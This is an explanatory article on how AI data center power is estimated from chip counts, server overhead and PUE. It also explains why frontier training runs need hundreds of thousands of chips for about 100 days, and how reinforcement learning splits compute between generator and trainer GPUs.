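# Why AI training clusters are so large, how efficient inference is, and what sets a data center's power use

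## What do training, inference and data center power mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses computers with specialized AI chips. Companies use these sites to experiment on AI models, train new ones and run finished ones for customers. The largest sites can draw about a gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts San Diego's average draw at about 800 million watts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* explains that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the fastest-growing source of AI's electricity demand.

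### What a model computes

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before the model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, units that average a little less than an English word. A common short word is usually one token and a long or rare word may be several, so a 100-word message comes to somewhat more than 100 tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

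Training is the search for good values of a model's weights. It usually begins with pretraining on existing text. The computers run a stretch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. They then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeat with more text. According to Ostrovsky, training a modern model uses a significant share of all the text on the internet. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to tasks, a scoring procedure rates them, and further changes to the weights make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model.

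Developers use computing for more than the run that produces the released model. They also test ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and start runs that fail or lead nowhere. "Research compute" means all of this computing, including final training runs. The distinction matters for any argument about what training costs, because companies use many times as much computing for the surrounding work as for final training runs, according to Epoch AI findings reported by Ostrovsky.

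Inference is the use of a model after training, when the weights no longer change. It has two phases. In prefill, the computers process the whole prompt. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Inference is called serving when the output goes to users. Developers also run models to test them or to generate training data, which counts as research compute.

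### Amounts and speeds of computation

Training and inference both come down to enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations on pairs of numbers, such as multiplications. Each one is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Ostrovsky puts a recent training run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. A chatbot's response takes on the order of 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 100 trillion.

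By these figures, a training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and they would reach a trillion responses if each asked a thousand questions.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Because these chips differ widely in speed, analysts measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed, rather than by counting chips.

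The conversion depends on the format of the numbers, because a chip works faster on shorter and less precise ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit numbers, on the ground that most frontier training runs use them as far as the group knows, and takes the H100's peak as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The computing power of a site in H100-equivalents is then

(number of chips × peak speed of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

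Stargate Abilene, for example, is a site in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimated its total peak speed in March 2026 at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents, regardless of which chips the site held.

Chips do not reach their peak speed in real work. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. People also use the word for the share of time a chip is busy, and the two measures can differ a great deal. At peak speed, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about a twentieth of a second to generate a response of 10¹⁴ FLOP, and both take longer at real utilization.

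### Power and energy

Energy and power differ in the same way as FLOP and FLOP per second, and much of the confusion about AI's electricity use comes from mixing them up. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy at a given moment, measured in watts (W). A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a million a megawatt (MW) and a billion a gigawatt (GW). Energy is the total used over time, and for electricity it is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy of one watt over one hour.

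Energy is power multiplied by time. In an example from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*, a 40-watt light bulb uses 200 watt-hours of energy in five hours. In ten hours it would use 400 watt-hours, but its power would still be 40 watts.

Engineers need to know both power and energy, for different purposes. Power determines how large cables, transformers and generators must be, so manufacturers rate them in kilowatts or megawatts. Fuel use and household bills depend on energy, which utilities state in kilowatt-hours, as IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, points out. A data center that draws one gigawatt for a day therefore uses 24 gigawatt-hours, not "a gigawatt a day".

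Using the same amount of energy in less time takes more power. Ostrovsky compares the energy for the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to a year's electricity for a town of 4,000 Americans. Using that much energy in three months would take four times the town's average power. Doubling the number of chips to halve the duration would double the power, while the energy would stay roughly the same. The power a training run needs therefore depends on how long the developer chooses to wait as well as on the run's size in FLOP. Epoch AI counts longer training runs among the trends that have held power demand down.

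### The power of a data center

A data center has more than one power figure, and public statements often don't specify which one is given. IT power is the power needed by the computing equipment: the AI chips, the servers that hold them, the switches that connect the servers, and data storage. Facility power is IT power plus everything else, chiefly cooling and the losses that occur when equipment converts electricity from one voltage to another. Epoch AI's record for Stargate Abilene in March 2026 lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Someone who compared the IT figure in one news story with the facility figure in another might wrongly conclude that the site had grown by 40 percent.

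Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. *PUE*, a glossary entry from The Green Grid, the industry body that developed the measure, defines it as the energy that enters the facility divided by the energy that the IT equipment uses. If cooling and other overhead used as much energy as the computers, the PUE would be 2.0. With no overhead, it would be 1.0, so a lower number is better, despite the name.

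Annual PUE compares a data center's total energy use with that of its computers over a year, while peak PUE compares their power use at the hottest, busiest hour, when cooling needs the most power. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports an annual PUE of 1.09 for the company's large data centers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. Annual PUE is the right figure for estimating how much electricity a site buys, and peak PUE is the right one for sizing its power supply. Neither measures how efficiently the computers use their power, so a data center whose servers drew power all day and computed nothing could still have an excellent PUE.

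Power capacity is the most power a site can take, and power draw is the power it takes at a given moment. Both are measured in megawatts. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking, with about 1,037 MW of IT power capacity. Its draw may be well below that. Epoch AI says the sites it tracks typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a one-gigawatt facility would use roughly 5,300 to 7,000 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with 8,760 if it always ran at full capacity.

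Few companies publish capacity figures, so Epoch AI estimates many of them from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images or, more reliably, from the number and type of chips where it knows them. Epoch AI calculates that about 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site that it lists at 1,000 MW could plausibly have 750 or 1,350. Many announcements also describe planned capacity, such as the roughly 1,925 MW that New Carlisle should reach in 2028.

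### A gigawatt site and a fraction of a watt-hour

The largest data centers have a capacity of about a gigawatt, enough electricity for around a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes only around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 40-watt bulb uses that much in less than a minute. Next to each other, these figures can make the estimate for a prompt seem far too low, or the data center far too big for its job.

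The gigawatt is the rate at which an entire site uses energy, while the 0.6 Wh is the total energy for one answer. Comparing them requires the number of answers per day. A site that drew one gigawatt around the clock and did nothing except answer such prompts would handle 40 billion of them daily, about five for every person on Earth. So a site can draw a gigawatt even if each prompt uses very little energy, provided there are enough prompts. Fewer are needed when each request uses more energy. Software agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing programs, process more input and produce longer output than a chatbot, and use substantially more energy per request.

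This arithmetic removes the contradiction but doesn't explain what the gigawatt sites are for. Billions of small requests could fill one, as could a single training run with enough chips working at once. The usual explanation is training, and the companies that build the sites have encouraged it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has projected that it will need data centers of 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028 to develop a single advanced model. In a separate statement about electricity prices, Anthropic wrote that training one frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power". When the largest training runs drew a little over 100 MW, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

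There are reasons to doubt the claim that training, rather than serving, accounts for the size of the largest sites. Epoch AI cautions that companies need not use a whole data center for one training run, since they can run many jobs side by side or divide a site among several users. Mosharaf Chowdhury, a computer scientist who measures the energy use of AI models, told Live Science in *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?* that inference doesn't really save energy compared with training, because "we have a massive number of people using it."

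The claim can mean that a company builds a site as large as it does because one training run needs that many chips in one place, or that training takes up most of the computing done there. The first could be true and the second false if a company built a site for one large run, finished the run in a few months, and served users from the same chips for the rest of the year. The word "training" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's 2 GW and 5 GW are for *developing* a model, which could include experiments and data generation as well as the final run. Outsiders can seldom settle the matter by looking at a site because, as Epoch AI notes, AI developers' deals to rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon are often secret for any given data center.

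## How does a number of chips become a number of megawatts?

Whatever a company uses a site for, the chips inside largely determine how much power the site needs. Anyone who knows their type and number can estimate the rest, because each layer of equipment around a chip adds a fairly predictable amount. The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE.

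Server power per chip is a server's maximum power divided by the number of AI chips in it. IT overhead is the power of all the computing equipment on the site divided by the power of its AI servers. Multiplying the number of chips by server power per chip and IT overhead gives IT power, and multiplying that by peak PUE gives facility power. Because the inputs are maximums, the result is the capacity the site needs, not its typical power use.

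### From one chip to 100,000

Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at up to 700 W, a figure called the thermal design power. The chip needs other hardware to work, so Nvidia's DGX H100 server combines eight H100s with two ordinary processors (CPUs), two terabytes of memory and four switch chips that connect the GPUs. Nvidia lists the server's maximum power as about 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU, 82 percent more than the chip's rating.

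The servers also need storage, switches to connect them, and machines to manage the system. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds 14 percent for this equipment, which brings IT power to about 1,453 W per H100. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the facility needs 1,744 to 2,035 W per chip.

The first phase of Colossus 1, xAI's original site near Memphis, had 100,000 chips of this generation in 2024. For 100,000 H100s, the chain runs as follows:

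- The chips alone take 100,000 × 700 W = 70 MW.
- The servers take 100,000 × 1,275 W = 127.5 MW.
- All the IT equipment takes 127.5 MW × 1.14, or about 145 MW.
- The facility takes 145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4, or 174 to 203 MW.

So one cluster could appear in different reports as 70, 145 or 200 MW without anyone having made a mistake.

The GB200 NVL72, from Nvidia's next generation, is a cabinet, or rack, of 72 GPUs that work together as one server. Its server power is 1,833 W per GPU, and its IT power is 14 percent higher, about 2,090 W. A site with 100,000 of these GPUs therefore needs about 209 MW of IT power, and 251 to 293 MW for the whole facility. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives almost the same IT power, allotting 1.2 MW to a block of eight racks, or 2,083 W for each of the 576 GPUs. This isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch AI took its figure of 14 percent from the same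 design.

The number of chips can be ambiguous, and misreading it can double or halve the estimated megawatts. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean 50,000 GPUs, and it checks several sources before settling on a count. Nvidia caused a similar confusion with its newest rack, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The company first named the rack NVL144, counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately, then went back to NVL72 for the same hardware.

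The result also depends on the choice of overhead factors. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a shorter method that multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82, to cover the rest of the server, switches, and storage, and then by an average PUE, which was 1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023. For 100,000 H100s, this method gives 145 MW for the whole facility, while the longer chain gives 145 MW for the IT equipment alone. The figures match by coincidence, as the shorter method leaves out the extra 14 percent for equipment outside the servers and uses a yearly average PUE rather than a peak.

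In a model of a typical site with 1 GW of IT capacity, Epoch AI also uses the average PUE of 1.14 and assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their capacity on average. Such a site would draw about 810 MW on average over the year, but its power supply would have to cover 1,200 to 1,400 MW at the peak PUEs used above.

### What the other 60 percent is

Epoch AI calculates that GPUs account for about 40 percent of facility power at a site full of GB200 racks with a peak PUE of 1.4. Total power is the GPUs' power multiplied by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment, and 1.4 for facility overhead. The product of the three factors is 2.44, so the GPUs' share is 1/2.44, or 41 percent.

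In a 100 MW facility, the GPUs would take about 41 MW. The other parts of the servers, such as CPUs and the connections between GPUs, would take about 22 MW, and the switches, storage and management machines outside the servers about 9 MW. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion would take the remaining 29 MW or so. The network's share depends on how many chips must exchange data and how fast, and the PUE depends mainly on the cooling system and the climate.

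The 40 percent figure is a rule of thumb for one kind of server in one kind of building. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the GPUs' share rises to 48 percent. At a site of H100 servers, which have more overhead per chip, it would be 34 to 40 percent. Epoch AI cautions that its factors come largely from reference designs and specifications, and that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

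Nvidia divides a 100 MW site differently, deducting 20 MW for facility overhead, 10 MW for losses in the racks and 10 MW for "operational inefficiency", which leaves 60 MW for AI work. The 20 MW corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, a little better than Epoch AI's 1.4. The 10 MW for inefficiency represents capacity that does no useful work while jobs fail, restart or save their progress, rather than the power of any particular equipment. The 60 MW can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 41 MW, which covers GPUs alone and makes no deduction for lost time.

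### Thirty gigawatts of chips

The same arithmetic gives a worldwide figure of about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, multiplied each number by the chip's rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to include everything else in a data center. The chips alone account for about 12 GW, which probably explains why The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) gave Epoch AI's figure as more than 10 GW.

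The multiplier of 2.5 is consistent with the 2.44 from the breakdown above, but both come from the GB200 design, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A single multiplier is also crude for a mixture of chips and buildings. If every site had a peak PUE of 1.2, the total would be about 25 GW.

The 30 GW also includes chips that companies had bought but not yet switched on. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes between 1.5 and 6 months to go from sale to operation. It estimates that about 69 percent of Google's chips and 74 percent of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. If 70 percent was typical, the chips in operation needed about 21 GW.

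The Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification organization, made a much lower estimate. It projected in 2025 that generative AI would account for 5 GW of IT load by the end of the year, or 6.5 GW for the facilities at its assumed PUE of 1.3. Some of the gap exists because the Uptime Institute estimated consumption, while Epoch AI's total of 21 GW is capacity. But at the 60 to 80 percent average that Epoch AI considers typical, chips with that capacity would still consume 13 to 17 GW. Epoch AI also included chips for other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Meta's platforms, while the Uptime Institute started from Nvidia's shipments alone. These differences all help explain why the Uptime Institute's estimate is lower, but it is unclear whether they account for the whole gap.

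Epoch AI's survey of individual sites provides a rough check on the 30 GW estimate. In late November 2026, the 96 sites it tracked had a combined facility capacity of 19.6 GW, and Epoch AI estimated that they held 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing power. If the remaining sites use power about as efficiently, the world total would be about 43 GW, which is plausible given a year of rapid building since that estimate. However, the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent, which puts the total between 25 and 65 GW.

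### Computing per megawatt

Two sites with the same power can have very different amounts of computing capacity, because newer chips generally do more arithmetic per watt. Sites are usually compared by H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Each H100 accounts for 1,453 W of IT power, so one megawatt supports about 690 of them. The GB200 uses 44 percent more power per GPU but is 2.53 times as fast, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

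The figures for the H100, Trainium2 and the two Blackwell systems (the GB200 and its successor, the GB300) follow from Epoch AI's parameters. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU, combine Nvidia's stated speed with the rack power in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a specification from the server maker Supermicro. They assume the same IT overhead of 14 percent.

| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
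|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | unpublished | about 871 W | 0.66 | 750 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 3,150 W | about 3,590 W | 8.84 | 2,460 |

Google's fleet of TPUs averages about 1,010 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Huawei's chips provide much less computing per megawatt than the H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. That site needs about two and a half times as much power as a GB200 site for the same computing.

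H100-equivalents are a limited measure because they count speed on 8-bit numbers. The GB300 therefore scores lower than the older GB200. According to Chu and colleagues, the GB300's improvement in arithmetic was 50 percent more speed on 4-bit numbers, which the scale does not count. Manufacturers' headline speeds are another problem. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists twice the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses, on the assumption that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip half of the arithmetic. Chu and colleagues write that programmers have mostly ignored the skipping feature because forcing so many numbers to zero makes models less accurate.

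These differences can change how sites rank. In late November 2026, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's list by IT power with 1,037 MW, while Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had 946 MW. By computing, Colossus 2 came first with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, Stargate Abilene second with 1.02 million on just 824 MW, and New Carlisle third with 818,000. New Carlisle had about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the figure for Trainium2, the chip that Epoch AI believes filled the site in 2025. Colossus 2 and Abilene had 1,180 and 1,240, in the range of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Epoch AI then updated its list to put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, so the site led in power as well.

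### The newest chips

Rubin makes the server term in the formula harder to determine because it has two standard power settings. Owners could lower the maximum power of earlier chips, and several large companies and AI labs did. Chu and colleagues put the Rubin GPU's maximum at 2,300 W in one setting and 1,800 W in the other, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell GPUs. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20 percent and its performance by considerably less.

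Supermicro sizes the cooling of a 72-GPU Rubin rack for 227 kW, or about 3,150 W per GPU. The Rubin edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a different system, with eight GPUs per server, that uses about 225 kW for 64 GPUs, or 3,500 W each. Starting from Supermicro's figure, the chain gives 3,590 W of IT power and 4.3 to 5.0 kW of facility power per GPU. Supermicro plans 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, or 4.3 kW each.

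Nvidia's figure is much lower, at 2.5 kW per GPU, because it specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW "AI factory", its term for an AI data center. The difference comes mainly from a package of hardware and software called MaxLPS. A conventional design reserves enough power for every rack to reach its peak at once, which seldom happens. MaxLPS shifts power between racks as their needs change, and Nvidia expects it to fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same site. At the Hot Chips 2026 conference, Nvidia also presented a feature that smooths out spikes in demand and lowers a Rubin rack's peak power in training by 13 percent, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

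The 2.5 kW figure needs caution because Nvidia bases it on an illustrative case of inference with a PUE of 1.1, and its testing of the Rubin system was still in progress. Dividing by that PUE leaves about 2,270 W for a GPU and its share of the other computing equipment, which is less than the GPU alone can draw at its higher setting. The 40,000 GPUs therefore couldn't all run at full power at once. Yet the speed Nvidia lists for the whole site is 40,000 times the full 8-bit speed of one GPU. That equals about 354,000 H100-equivalents, or 3,540 per megawatt of facility power. The ordinary calculation, which reserves full power for every chip, gives 1,760 to 2,050 per megawatt.

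### How far off the estimates can be

Companies rarely publish all the terms in the formula, so estimates of a site's power carry errors from several sources. One is the IT overhead, for which Epoch AI uses a central value of 1.14 and a range of 1.00 to 1.35. Across that range, the IT power of 100,000 H100s could be anywhere from 128 MW to 172 MW.

The number of chips at most sites is unknown, so Epoch AI starts with satellite images. It counts the cooling units, uses the number and size of their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and converts the total into IT power. It then infers the likely chip type from what the owner was buying at the time and applies the formula in reverse to estimate the number of chips. This method fails for Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

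The cooling method's estimates agree well with other estimates where Epoch AI can compare them. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same. Where Epoch AI had another estimate, the method gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the method on these same comparisons, so the agreement is less convincing. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

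Misidentified equipment can cause a bigger mistake. Epoch AI's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI judges that about one in five of its IT power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. At Stargate Abilene, for example, figures for each building's facility power from six sources, including direct reports of power capacity, cooling equipment and chip numbers, range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

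Spending offers a check that doesn't depend on buildings. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, but did not specify whether this was IT or facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is far more likely and converts the figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Epoch also estimates 1.64 million from chip rental prices and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

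With errors of this size, New Carlisle's 10 percent lead in power over Colossus 2 in November 2026 was too small to rank the two with certainty. The difference in efficiency between their chips is more certain. Trainium2 would provide about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the favorable end of Epoch AI's range, while the GB200 would provide about 1,020 even with the highest IT overhead that Epoch AI considers likely.

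## Why does one training run need so many chips at once?

A training run needs so many chips because it involves so much arithmetic and developers want it finished within months. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). One H100 chip would take about 45,000 years to do that many at the utilization typical of training, while about 165,000 of them could do it in 100 days.

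### Why developers keep using more compute

Developers train with more compute because it has made models better in a predictable way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

error ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. On this curve, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit the curve, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

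Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text, since every token passes through the weights. Doubling both roughly quadruples the FLOP. Researchers disagreed about how to divide additional compute between the two. Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model faster than the text, according to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind instead concluded that both should grow at about the same rate. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted its own scaling laws and tested their predictions at larger scales.

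Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in total. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a nonprofit energy research institute, gave a rate of 4.2-fold a year since 2018 for a somewhat broader set of models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than two years later, xAI's Grok 3 took about 20 times as much.

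Training runs have not grown steadily at every company. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 from that February. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (autumn 2025), Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gave a more practical explanation than some commentators, who thought scaling had stopped working. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in early 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them for months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning offered comparable improvements for a small fraction of the compute. OpenAI went back to larger runs in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its largest ever.

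Training methods have become more efficient, but so far developers have used the savings to train more capable models rather than to reduce their demand for chips. EPRI's study cites an estimate that new methods cut the compute needed to reach the same result by about two-thirds each year. DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

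### From FLOP to chips

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilization × duration).

Chip speed is the peak in FLOP per second, utilization is a share of that peak, and duration is in seconds. For a run of Grok 4's size on H100s over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it gives

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 165,000 chips.

At about 1,453 W of IT power per H100, these chips need about 240 MW, or 290 to 340 MW for the whole facility.

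The speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is the H100's peak on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit peak. The 35 percent is the middle of EPRI's range for large training runs. At 30 percent, the same run would need 193,000 chips, and at 40 percent, 145,000. Training with 8-bit numbers would in theory halve the number of chips, but the reduction could be smaller because lower precision can make training less effective and chips may fall further short of their peak speed.

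The formula gives sensible results for real runs. According to leaked figures in the Transformer article, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 30 percent utilization. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days, which implies at most 39 percent. These are weak checks, because analysts often estimate an unpublished run's FLOP from its chips and duration.

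A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 330,000 H100s for 100 days at the same settings. With You's minimum of 200,000, it would take about 165 days unless utilization were unusually high.

The next table applies the formula to the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over different durations. The last column is the energy used by the chips alone, at their rated 700 W.

| Duration | H100s needed | IT power | Energy of the chips |
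|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 331,000 | 480 MW | 278 GWh |
| 100 days | 165,000 | 240 MW | 278 GWh |
| 200 days | 83,000 | 120 MW | 278 GWh |
| 365 days | 45,000 | 66 MW | 278 GWh |

Finishing a training run in half the time takes about twice as many chips but only slightly more energy, because a larger cluster needs more equipment to connect its chips and it is harder to keep all of them busy.

### Why developers don't take a year

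By the formula, a developer willing to wait a year could train Grok 4 at a 66 MW site, which is small by current standards. But most large runs whose length is public lasted about 100 days. Meta trained Llama 3 405B for 90 days, for example. Among the recent large models listed in EPRI's study, Falcon-180B had the longest run, at 180 days.

One reason to keep runs short is that chips and training methods improve quickly. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and release date and has to settle on its chips and methods when the run begins. Starting earlier leaves more time to compute, but on older chips with older methods. If progress multiplies the useful work from each dollar by g every year, a run of T years does useful work in proportion to

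T × g⁻ᵀ,

which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together they make g about 4.05, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation has the same median, with a range of 6 to 14 months. An older version, from 2022, put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

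This argument is only a weak reason to avoid a one-year run, which by the same formula would do about 6 percent less useful work than the ideal run of 8.6 months. It also doesn't explain why developers stop at 100 days, since a 100-day run would do about 29 percent less than the ideal run.

Competition explains the short runs better. A developer that trains for a year has no new model to sell from that run until it finishes, while its rivals release one every few months. OpenAI could have held back GPT-5 for another year and trained a much larger model, but according to Transformer it was under intense pressure to release something better sooner. A long run is also risky because it ties the developer to one design. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit to a large run.

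Runs have nevertheless become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At this rate, it estimates, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a plausible range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once developers can't lengthen runs further, they will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

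### Reinforcement learning as inference inside training

Pretraining uses existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the text it is trained on. Part of the training run is therefore inference, even though no user sees the output.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which some GPUs, called generators, ran the model and others, called trainers, changed its weights. In the basic setup, the generators took 48 math problems at a time and wrote 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. Each attempt could have up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. The trainers then adjusted the weights to favor attempts that scored above the average for their problem, and the generators continued with the new weights. One run repeated this cycle about 7,400 times.

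The two groups of GPUs need different connections. The attempts don't depend on one another, so generators working on separate attempts have little to exchange. At full length, all 768 attempts would total about 11 million tokens, or about 44 megabytes at four bytes each. The 8 billion weights of the model in this experiment take up much more, about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the trainers have to send them only once per update.

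The generators can also tolerate some delay in receiving new weights. In the most efficient setup that Khatri and colleagues tested, the generators wrote continuously and switched to new weights whenever these arrived, even halfway through an attempt. The trainers paused only if they got eight updates ahead. The final performance was about the same as with the more common method, in which the generators finish a whole batch of attempts with the old weights, but the continuous setup needed less compute because the GPUs were idle less often.

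A developer could therefore put many of the generators in another building, or use chips that would be unsuitable for pretraining. EPRI's study similarly notes that the infrastructure for this kind of training may differ from pretraining clusters and could make it easier to spread a run over several places. But the trainers still have to work closely together, and a model too large for one chip needs fast connections among the chips that hold each copy.

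Reinforcement learning also changes the number of chips a run needs. The formula still applies, but generators and trainers use different shares of their chips' peak speed, so a developer has to calculate the chips for each separately. At first the extra compute was small. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which equals about 42 GPUs running for 100 days and 3.75 percent of the compute for its pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute then grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. It can't keep growing so quickly once it is comparable to pretraining, because each tenfold increase would then multiply the cost of the whole run.

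Reinforcement learning has scaling laws too, but their shape is different. For a fixed model and set of problems, Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ).

The score is the share of test problems the model solves, C is compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The score climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a ceiling. The curve closely predicted a run's results up to 100,000 GPU-hours when fitted to only the first 50,000.

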